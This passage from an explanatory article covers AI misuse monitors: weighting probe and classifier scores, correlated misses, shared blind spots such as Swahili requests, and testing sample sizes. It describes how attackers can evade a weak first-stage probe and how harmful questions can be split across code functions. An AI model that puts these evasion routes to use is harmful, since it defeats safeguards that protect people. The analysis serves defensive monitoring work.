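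Averaging the scores can also cause the system to miss variants that the probe handles badly, because a low probe score can outweigh a high classifier score. With the weights in the 2026 system, a probe score of −2 and a classifier score of 2 give 0.55 × (−2) + 0.45 × 2 = −0.2. If the threshold were 0, the system would not flag the conversation, although the classifier alone would have.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who can reliably make the weaker first-stage monitor score a prompt as harmless will never face the stronger monitor. An unusual language or format absent from the probe's training data could have the same effect even when the user isn't trying to evade detection.

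Monitoring the answer as well as the request can catch attacks that a probe misses in the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful question across functions in a piece of code and ask the model to reassemble it. The question becomes easier to detect once the model starts writing it out, as the hidden word "bomb" did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### When two monitors miss the same requests

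Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful requests, and the system flags a request if either one does. If their errors are independent, the system misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful requests. If they miss exactly the same requests, the system still misses 10%, and the second monitor adds nothing. Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 between their misses raises the system's miss rate from 1% to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 3.7%.

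A single shared blind spot can create most of this overlap. Suppose 5% of harmful requests are in Swahili and neither monitor catches any of them. If each monitor also misses about 5.3% of the other harmful requests, its overall miss rate is 10%. Even if their errors on those other requests are independent, 5.3% of all harmful requests get past both monitors, including every one in Swahili.

There is some evidence that probes and text classifiers make different errors, so each can catch some attacks the other misses. On about 7,000 attempts by human testers to obtain information about weapons, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores had with each other. Combining the probe with the text classifier also stopped substantially more attacks than either alone. They used the test data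 to choose how to weight the two scores, but equal weights worked almost as well.

The correlation covers all the attacks, so it could be low overall and still be high for one language or format. The probe and the classifiers also learned from the same kind of synthetic data. If that data lacks a variant, neither has had examples of it, and reading activations instead of text doesn't change that.

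Separate text classifiers may share blind spots for a similar reason. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that the multilingual data behind both PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which is reported to cover 119 languages, relies substantially on machine translations of English safety data. Both could miss a threat worded in a way no English speaker would use. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on PolyGuard's training data, so combining those two would probably help less than their separate scores suggest.

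Probes with different directions don't necessarily make different errors. Llorente-Saguer trained one probe on each activation dimension's maximum across the prompt and another on the last token's activations. Their directions were about 73° apart on average, but each probe separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the other's activations.

A developer therefore has to measure the overlap within each variant by collecting the harmful requests that the probe missed and counting how many the second monitor catches. By the same sample-size rule, to show that the second monitor misses at most 5% of the harmful Swahili requests that the probe misses, the developer needs about 60 of those requests, and the second monitor must catch them all. If the probe misses 10% of harmful Swahili requests, the developer has to test about 600 to find 60 that it misses.
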